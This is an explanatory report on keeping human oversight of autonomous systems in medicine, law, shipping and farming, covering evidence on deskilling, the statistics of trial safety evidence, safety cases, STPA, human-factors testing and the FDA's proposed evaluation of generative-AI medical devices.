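Oversight depends on a person who can do the task, or at least recognise when the machine has done it badly. But an autonomous system takes over the work that teaches people these skills and keeps them in practice. A trial of remote navigators today would test people who learned to handle ships at sea, and their successors may not have that experience.

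An example with invented figures shows how quickly officers can lose practice as software improves. Suppose an officer on a ship's bridge changes course for other vessels 500 times a year. If software handles 99% of these encounters, an officer ashore who supervises three such ships handles 15 a year. If the software improves to 99.9%, that officer handles only one or two a year, and these are probably among the hardest. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

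### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning it wrong

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for doctors who teach, distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill, from two other problems. "Never-skilling" is failing to develop an essential skill, and "mis-skilling" is learning the wrong behaviour from an AI's errors or bias. A radiologist who stops noticing faint shadows after years of working with software has been deskilled. A trainee solicitor who has never read a long contract from beginning to end may be an example of never-skilling. A doctor whose chatbot always overlooks the same drug interaction may be mis-skilled and come to believe that the combination is safe.

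Mis-skilling may be the hardest of these problems to notice, because the doctor still feels competent. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated diagnostic task with help from an AI that made systematic errors. When the help stopped, they kept making the same errors.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tried to prevent this. Participants classified 60 pictures of tissue with an AI's help and then 25 alone, judging whether each had more dark or light cells. Students copied fewer of the AI's errors if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

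The disease was fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge to check the AI's advice against. An experienced doctor might be less swayed by it. But a reviewer who has come to make the AI's most common mistakes will approve them when the AI makes them.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

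*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the software was on for some days and off for others, and doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place.

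The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before it was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The confidence interval for this six-percentage-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used such software.

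The doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Differences between the patients could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more often male, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Some of the fall could also be chance, because the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop.

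The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with the software on. This was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Deskilling could explain the lower rate if the software made up for only part of the lost skill. A heavier workload could explain it too, since it would affect every examination.

Doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations. The study therefore doesn't show that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths, but it included too few of them to rule this out.

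Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested in a letter about the study that doctors who use AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is unavailable or wrong. In reply to this and other letters, three of the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

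### Later studies in Norway, Japan and Canada

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

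| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. They also detected no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

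Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

A Japanese study counts against that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) examined a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, the AI stayed in use there, but detection in the other rooms did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI. However, three years of experience could have masked some loss of skill.

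*Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) examined a different skill, identifying a polyp's type by eye. At a Montreal hospital, the accuracy of unassisted diagnoses did not change significantly over more than four years. But 12 of the 30 doctors never used the diagnosis software, so they could not have lost any skill from using it.

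Only the Polish researchers found a decline. A large, lasting loss of detection skill now looks unlikely among experienced doctors who still do many examinations unaided, but a smaller loss remains possible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, also treats the evidence for deskilling as weak, though the Polish study is the only colonoscopy study of skill retention it assesses. Even so, 77% of physicians in an American survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (cited in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

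### Lawyers who never do the routine work

Junior lawyers have traditionally developed their judgement by reviewing large numbers of documents. Legal Cheek's *Junior lawyer development at risk as AI takes over volume work* (2026) describes interviews with 16 leaders of large commercial firms, where AI is taking over much of this work. Legal Futures' *Lawyers worried about impact of AI on training next generation* reports on a survey of 873 British lawyers for LexisNexis, a legal research company. In the survey, 72% feared that juniors who use AI would struggle to develop legal reasoning, and only 2% thought it strengthened their learning. These are opinions, often from people who learned by the old method and may overrate it.

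A randomised trial gave a more encouraging result. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) tested about 100 second- and third-year law students, who had to combine legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and revise a memo. One group used AI from the start. Midwest Frontier AI, a website that reviewed the trial, points out that the other group used it only for the final editing.

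The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early did better at a later stage without it, which surprised the researchers. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, said that legal training teaches people to question answers and test them with hypothetical cases. If that explains the result, the students benefited partly because they had learned some law before they used the AI. The trial also covered only one short series of tasks, so it can't show what happens to a trainee who skips several years of document review.

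Experiments outside law have found mixed effects of AI on learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last stage, perhaps partly because people who were struggling asked more often. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave some undergraduates AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic. The gains lasted at least a week after the students lost access.

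One plausible explanation is that AI helps learners when they still do the reasoning and harms them when it replaces that reasoning. Trainees who only approve the software's summary of a contract miss the practice they would get from reading the contract themselves and then comparing their notes with the summary. In *Legal talent 2.0*, the large law firm Simmons & Simmons accepts that trainees may no longer learn the same skills just from exposure to routine work, and that firms may have to design training more carefully.

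### Ships and farms

No study like the colonoscopy ones seems to exist for remote ship operators. The closest evidence is an aviation study, cited by the Polish researchers, that links heavy use of automation to weaker manual flying. Many of today's operators have worked at sea, so a decline in skill may not appear for years. Because the MASS Code lets governments count work ashore as sea service, an officer could remain qualified without recently handling a ship.

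Training new officers is a separate problem, because they learn by standing watches under experienced officers and can't do that on a crewless ship. If crewless ships take over short, simple routes first, junior officers may lose some of the easiest places to learn.

In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, navigators did no better overall than gamers at supervising simulated vessels, which gives some reason to doubt that sea time is essential. But it didn't test whether a gamer could tell from a skipper's radio call that a trawler had fouled its nets and couldn't turn.

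There is even less evidence from farms. Satellite steering is so common that many drivers are probably worse than their parents were at steering straight rows by hand. This rarely endangers anyone, but it would matter more if farmers forgot how to move a stopped tractor safely off a slope or free a jammed implement, because they still do these jobs when the machine can't.

### When a skill may lapse

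New technology often makes old skills unnecessary without doing harm. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision, since its performance can change as the world changes. Rosenbluth reports both views in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*

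Ahmad's reply is compatible with letting some skills lapse. Grover, a physician, argues that medical educators should decide which skills to give up and which to maintain at a basic level for safety. A skill can safely lapse only if nobody is relying on a person to use it in an emergency.

Applying this test means asking what would happen if the machine failed, and who would respond. If a tractor's steering fails, the tractor can stop until a technician comes, so the farmer doesn't need to know how to drive a perfectly straight row. If a clinic's colonoscopy software fails, the clinic can postpone most examinations. But the doctor still needs to stay skilled at spotting growths, because the software may miss one while appearing to work normally, and the doctor is the only person looking.

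People clearly need to keep their ship-handling skills as long as the MASS Code expects them to be ready to take over. Before letting those skills lapse, an owner must give the ship a way to stay safe without a person taking over.

The test should also cover the withdrawal of a whole system. If a regulator suspended a service that renewed prescriptions for half a state, doctors would have to take back all that work at once. One clinic can let its staff lose a skill and send patients elsewhere, but this doesn't work if every other clinic has done the same.

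### Unassisted work, simulators and tests

The most common proposal is to switch the AI off at set times so that people do the work themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without AI. The Polish study casts some doubt on the idea. After AI was introduced, the doctors in that study still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice. If their skills declined, unassisted work alone wasn't enough to prevent it. The lower detection rate may instead have had another cause, in which case the study gives no reason to think that so much practice is necessary.

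Checking individual doctors may take longer than hospitals expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one doctor's rate, a hospital would need about 820 unassisted examinations before the change and another 820 after it. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known growths would be faster, although doctors who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

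Simulators suit emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to practise on a real ship. Airline pilots, who use autopilots, already receive special training to keep up their skills. It isn't known how often a remote navigator would need simulator training. A shipping company could find out by assigning navigators at random to practise monthly, quarterly or yearly, then testing them all on the same unexpected simulated emergency.

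Tests without AI can also keep people who never learned a skill out of jobs that depend on it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use in practice records went with slower growth in skill among users without links to elite contests, but not among users with such links. The researchers think contests that ban AI may select people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that a test without AI can distinguish between people whose AI-assisted work looks equally good.

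English solicitors don't have to pass such a test regularly. The SRA's *Annual assessment of continuing competence 2026* (2026) describes a system that relies on solicitors to reflect on their practice and record their training, on firms' own controls, and on clients and others to report concerns. The regulator might not notice a solicitor who could no longer draft a claim unaided while the software's drafts were good.

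### Data that would decide the matter

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing data can't answer this question. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people, but they show how people apply the skills they already have, not whether those people are forming new ones.

For experienced doctors, Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for some periods with AI and others without it, in random order. Hospitals should keep the number of patients per day constant and record how long each examination takes, since workload was the main weakness of the Polish comparison. The trials should last for years and include some doctors who almost never work unaided, because existing studies provide little evidence about them.

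The effects on trainees need a longer study. Law firms could randomly assign new trainees either to do a fixed share of document review by hand for two years or to use AI from the first day, then follow both groups for at least five years. Shipping regulators could record when each remote operator last served at sea and compare this with their performance in a simulator. The IMO could still include this in the data it collects during its experience-building phase.

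Each study should test every year how well people do the task unaided and how well they find errors planted in the machine's work, because one ability may decline without the other. A hospital could accept doctors becoming slower at writing treatment plans if they still caught the same share of bad ones and it didn't need them to take over. But if they caught a smaller share each year, their approval would protect patients less and less, even if the hospital's review rules stayed the same.

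## What evidence of safety should come before and after release?

A trial of a fairly safe system often ends without a failure. Companies like to quote such results, but their strength as evidence of safety depends mostly on the size of the trial.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

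(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a system would complete *n* cases without a failure less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If Utah's doctors had found nothing wrong with the renewals for Doctronic's first 250 patients, up to 1.2% of renewals could still have been unsafe. That would be 360 a year for a service that handles 30,000. Checking 250 patients in each drug class, with the same result, would give the same limit for each class. In fact, doctors later flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns.

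The rule also works for hours. Monarch's record of 1,300 hours without an accident excludes only rates worse than about one accident every 430 hours. The record is still consistent with a tractor that works 1,000 hours a year and averages two accidents a year.

These calculations assume that each case has the same chance of failing, regardless of the others, that later cases resemble those in the trial, and that nobody changes the system. Monarch's hours came from two farms with people at hand, so they are weak evidence about an unattended tractor on a hillside elsewhere. If dust causes most failures, 1,300 hours might include only a few days dusty enough to test the cameras. LawFairy's founder cites thousands of correct test results. Three thousand would put the error rate below 0.1% if they were a random sample of clients' cases, but tests that lawyers write from the rules won't include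 an exception that nobody thought of.

The limit also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of them, it rises to 3/(*n* · *d*). In the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, doctors corrected roughly 30% of the errors. If Utah's reviewers did no better, 250 renewals without an objection would still be consistent with a failure rate of 4%.

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 3,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out one above one in 10,000 takes 30,000. Good systems will often fail this test. A system that fails on average once in 3,000 cases is three times better than the one in 1,000 target, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. A regulator can allow for this by accepting one or two failures in a longer trial. For the one in 1,000 target, the trial would need about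 4,700 cases if one failure is allowed and 6,300 if two are.

Autonomous farm machines may already have run long enough to provide useful evidence of safety. They had worked 350,000 hours worldwide by 2023, but the count did not cover injuries. If there were none, that would rule out an injury rate above about one per 117,000 hours for machines like those.

### Building a safety case

No affordable trial can rule out very rare accidents just by counting how many occur, so engineers in dangerous industries also use other kinds of evidence. They combine all the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

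A safety case starts with a claim that includes the operating limits. For a driverless orchard sprayer, the claim might be that it won't injure anyone while it sprays mapped rows in daylight with no crew in that part of the orchard. The maker then divides this into smaller claims that somebody can check: if a person walks in anyway, the sprayer detects them early enough to stop; it also stops if a camera fails; and the supervisor doesn't restart it while someone is close.

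Each of these needs its own evidence, such as tests with dummies, deliberate camera faults, or trials with supervisors. The maker also has to list its assumptions. If the argument depends on the farm telling the supervisor where crews are working, someone has to check after release that the farm does so.

This format makes gaps easier to find. For example, a thousand hours without an incident can support the claim that the sprayer detects people only if people walked in front of it during those hours.

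The weakness of a safety case is that its writers know the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption among those involved that the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator should therefore have someone independent of the maker look for possible accidents that the case leaves out.

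### Accidents in which nothing breaks

One method for that search is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers using older methods mostly look for parts that might break and estimate how often they will. Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control, and counts the supervisor, manager and company as controllers, along with the software.

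The analyst first names the harm to prevent and the conditions that could lead to it, then draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The analyst then asks how each order could be unsafe, and finally why somebody might give it anyway.

Suppose an autonomous orchard sprayer stops at an obstacle and sends a picture to a supervisor, who is watching five other machines and can order it to continue. The aim is to keep the wheels and the spray from injuring anyone. The supervisor's orders can be unsafe in four ways.

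| How an order can be unsafe | With the sprayer |
|---|---|
| The supervisor gives it at the wrong time or place | Restarts the sprayer while a worker is behind the tank |
| The supervisor doesn't give it | Leaves the sprayer running after a crew enters the next row |
| It comes too early or too late | Stops the sprayer after the wind has carried spray onto the crew |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Lifts a stop order before the last worker has left |

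In the first row of the table, the sprayer has stopped for a fallen branch, and a worker has moved the branch and gone behind the machine to look at a blocked nozzle. The camera faces forward, so the picture shows a clear path. That morning the farm manager sent a pruning crew into the orchard and told the crew's foreman but not the supervisor. Three other machines are waiting, so the supervisor orders a restart.

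The camera, the software and the radio link all worked as designed, so a list of component failure rates wouldn't include this accident. The analysis suggests that the maker could prevent it by adding rear cameras, or a switch on the sprayer that only the worker who set it can release. The farm could enter its crews in a shared schedule that keeps the sprayer out of occupied rows, and assign fewer machines to each supervisor. Because some of these measures are up to the farm, the maker can't write a complete safety case alone.

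STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and the list of unsafe orders can become very long. The method also depends on the analysts' knowledge of the work. Someone who has never cleared a blocked nozzle may not think of the worker behind the tank, which is a good reason to include farmworkers in the analysis.

### Testing the supervisor along with the sprayer

Human-factors testing checks whether people can do what the safety case relies on them to do. It begins with a task analysis, which breaks the job into steps. To restart an autonomous sprayer, for example, the supervisor has to notice the alert, open the picture, look at every side, check where the crews are, decide, and give the order. For each step, the analyst records what information the supervisor needs, how long the step takes and what a mistake could cause. The trials then focus on the steps where a mistake could hurt someone.

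Trial participants should resemble the people who will do the job. The engineer who designed a screen is a poor substitute for a foreman who had an hour's training last month and is reading it on a phone in bright sun. Participants work without help while researchers record their errors and near-errors, then ask what led to each one. An error that several people make for the same reason usually calls for a design change, because a warning in the manual seldom prevents it.

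Developers commonly rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale that began at NASA. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale for human readiness in 2021. At its lower levels, researchers study the users and their tasks. By level seven, representative users have tested the system where it will work, and at level nine it is in use and its owners are monitoring how people perform with it. A sprayer could be at level eight for technology but level four for human readiness, meaning that the machine is nearly finished but supervisors have tried only parts of the job. Reporting both ratings makes that gap easy to see, though a company that rates itself has an incentive to inflate them.

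Small trials find common problems but usually miss rare ones. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each group of users in the final test of a medical device. If a flaw would affect one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it. If it would affect one in 100, the chance is only 14%. Even a test in which none of the 15 people has a failure is consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%.

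Trials also tend to show people more emergencies than the job does. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people doing a search task designed to resemble baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A supervisor will probably spot workers more reliably in a test where every fifth picture contains one than on a job where one appears twice a year. Developers can make emergencies rare in trials too, but the trials then have to run much longer.

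### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

A trial can measure how often a retinal test is right, but it can't cover every question a chatbot might receive. In August 2026 the FDA set out how it might evaluate such software in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stressed that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and left open whether it has the legal powers to do everything the paper describes.

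The FDA would rate each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only provide information. A device acting alone poses less risk when it prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection than when it starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

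In the agency's view, an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it. Software for patients may be rated as more consequential than the same software for doctors, because patients can't check the answer. On this grid, Nolla's acne prescriptions and Doctronic's blood thinner prescriptions would have the same rating for independence once doctors stopped reviewing them beforehand, but very different ratings for consequences.

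Testing before release would have two parts, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is a set of benchmarks, tests that a developer can run thousands of times without involving a patient. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | Whether the device refers urgent cases quickly, without referring everyone |
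| Safety | Scope | Whether users can push it into tasks outside its limits, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Whether it expresses false confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical skill | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
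| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units and implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear wording, pressure on the patient and automation bias |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Groups of patients | Dialects, accents, literacy and demographic groups |
| Agents only | Multi-step work | Safe planning, faulty tools and a human check before irreversible steps |

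The developer would have to test the finished product, because its instructions, data sources and screens affect what the underlying model does. It would also set the pass mark in advance. Thirty thousand answers without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.01%, but only for questions like those in the benchmark. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect. Examiners can test a doctor on a sample of topics because a person who handles hard cases well can usually handle easy ones, but this may not be true of a language model.

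The second part, clinical confirmation, tests whether the results hold up in practice. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and risk to patients:

1. The developer runs the device on real patients' past data.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on current cases but its outputs stay hidden from those giving care.
3. Actors trained to play patients use the device.
4. Clinicians judge its work on real cases.
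5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

Shadow deployment would suit a renewal service because patients could answer the chatbot's questions just before a doctor interviewed them independently at an ordinary appointment. Running three thousand such cases would expose nobody to an unsafe renewal. At 15 minutes each, the interviews would take 750 hours of doctors' time, which isn't much for a company that hopes to renew tens of thousands of prescriptions a year.

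### Accepting more doubt before release

The FDA also asked whether it should sometimes accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. The law firm WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring in the proposal. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Or the company could watch for drift, a gradual loss of performance as patients, data or software change.

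Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, strongly supports this exchange and asked the FDA for it in 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring after release catches failures nobody could have predicted.

Monitoring after release is necessary, particularly for software whose maker relies on another company's language model, because that company may change the model without warning. But monitoring catches a failure only after it has reached a patient. It works best when harm is visible, appears quickly and can be reversed, like a rash from an acne cream. The software's maker also has less reason to look for failures once it has customers to lose.

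Adrienne Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, doubts that the FDA will make the exchange. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), she points out that existing guidance already lets data gathered after release resolve some uncertainty about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. New monitoring rules might also require new legal powers.

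### Comments on the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that different reviewers would rate the same device the same way. It also opposes sharp boundaries, because manufacturers would design products to fall just inside the easier category. Both requests are sensible, though without boundaries it is harder for a company to know which tests it must run.

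The Chamber would replace general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when to refer a patient. This would prevent a company from advertising a device as generally competent, but a fixed list of tasks could miss how the device behaves when a conversation moves beyond them. The Chamber also wants the risk rating to reflect whether a human reviews the output before it reaches the patient, and how qualified that reviewer is. A qualified reviewer lowers the risk only by the share of errors they catch, so a company that wants a lower risk rating for using one should measure that share.

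*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Making developers responsible would reduce the risk of a doctor becoming a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. However, a developer can't control how many outputs a hospital gives each doctor to check, so the hospital should be responsible for that.

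Lenz sees no answer yet to the earlier question of how a developer should decide what counts as a pass when the device's outputs vary and its software keeps changing. Covington, another law firm, notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and that formal policy may be months or years away.

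Respondents to an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices disagreed about monitoring. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed new universal requirements, saying they would duplicate existing quality rules, Healthcare Dive reported. The American Hospital Association wanted the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis (ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*). Companies could release improvements sooner, but each substantial change makes evidence from earlier versions less applicable.

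### Stages, samples and reports

Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. Each stage should include enough cases to justify the next. Even if Nolla's first 100 prescriptions were all sound, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Another 400 sound prescriptions would lower that limit to 0.6%, provided the software stayed the same. The operating limits can also widen in stages, starting, for instance, with drugs whose side effects patients can see.

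Doctors then review a sample of renewals for faults that the early stages missed. If they check a random 5% and recognise every bad renewal they see, an average of 20 bad renewals will go out for each one they find. If they recognise only half, 40 will go out. This ratio doesn't depend on how common the fault is, though a rarer fault takes longer to find. A company can use the same staff more effectively by checking every blood thinner renewal and fewer renewals for blood pressure tablets.

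A random sample of cases includes some that the software classified as routine, which reviewers would miss if they waited for it to flag problems. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare a doctor who supervises an autonomous system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. They also warn that outside researchers will depend on companies to share data voluntarily. A regulator could make access to this data a condition of release.

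Incident reports can reveal problems that reviewers would never see in the software's own records, such as a patient bleeding a week later. They are a poor basis for calculating incident rates, because many people don't report, and a rise in reports may only mean that reporting has become easier.

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they give earlier warning. They are also easier to hide, especially if recording one would delay a product. American aviation has a partial solution: since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. A farm version would need to protect workers from their employers as well as from regulators. Automatic logs can't replace such reports because they omit near misses the machine didn't detect, such as when a tractor's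 cameras fail to pick up a worker.

### When to withdraw a system

Before a system is released, a regulator should write the rule for withdrawing it, because customers, investors and perhaps patients will later depend on it. Some events, such as a death that the software probably caused, should lead to immediate suspension, and for less serious failures the rule should set a numerical threshold.

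Suppose the regulator will accept one serious error in 1,000 renewals and doctors check 3,000 a year. A system exactly at that limit would make three serious errors a year on average. If the regulator suspends the service at seven, it would suspend a system at the limit by chance in about 3% of years, and a system with three times that error rate in about 79%. Suspending at five would catch more bad systems but also stop more acceptable ones, so the choice should depend on how serious the errors are and what patients would do without the service.

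The rule should also include a plan for who takes over the next morning. A tractor can stay in its shed, but the owner of a crewless ship would need officers who could take it to port.

### Better than whom?

Whether one error in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the alternative. For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care patients would get without the device, which may be no care at all. Digital Health Insights notes that it's unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability, or whether it would reassure patients.

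An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 1,000 people need a prescription renewed. Of these, 700 would see a doctor, and 2% of them would come to harm. The other 300 would go without their tablets, and 10% of them would come to harm. Software would harm 3% of its users.

| Who uses the software | People harmed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 |
| Everybody | 30 |
| Only those who would go without | 23 |

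The software is worse than a doctor but much better than no care. Releasing it to everyone would reduce harm overall, but seven more of the people who had a doctor would be hurt. Limiting it to people without a doctor would give the best result. That may be hard to enforce, since a patient with a doctor may prefer a $4 renewal at midnight, but the company could at least measure how many of its customers would otherwise have gone without care.

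Comparing an autonomous system with no service at all is fair only for the people it serves. A vineyard picker gains little from a driverless tractor in the next row, so the tractor's safety for the picker should be compared with a careful driver's, even if the farmer couldn't find a driver. Similarly, Garfield's clients may gain from a cheap claim that they would otherwise have abandoned, but the people they sue are entitled to a claim as accurate as a competent solicitor's.

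Comparing a system with the best professional makes sense where people already get that standard of care. British breast screening gives women two readers and arbitration, so software that only matched an average single reader would make screening worse. Elsewhere, requiring a system to match the best professional could keep out one that would improve on the care most people receive. But a system that matches doctors' overall error rate can still make errors that no competent doctor would make. A regulator could therefore require average performance overall and set a stricter limit on fatal errors.

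### What each view would accept

Supporters of delegation would accept a system that does a narrow task as well as the average professional or, where people now have no service, one that is better than nothing. They should state the failure rate they have in mind and test the system on enough cases to measure it. For example, 250 renewals are too few to establish a failure rate of one in 1,000, even if reviewers agree with the system on all of them.

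Supporters of prior review would compare the software with a qualified person who knows the patient or client. Some of them, such as the American College of Physicians, might then accept autonomous renewals if the evidence was independent and good enough. But proposing prior review as the safeguard is also a claim about safety, so its supporters should have to show how many errors reviewers catch under a normal workload.

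Researchers who hold the design view would test the people and the machine together and compare them with the arrangement they would replace. These researchers could accept weaker software if its supervisors reliably made up for its weaknesses, or reject excellent software if its supervisors couldn't take over in time.

A shadow trial of 3,000 renewals would give Doctronic's founders and the American College of Physicians the same figures to debate. Failure-rate data wouldn't persuade a doctor who thinks a physician should be involved in every prescription, or a union official who objects to all driverless tractors, because their objections don't depend on how often the systems fail.
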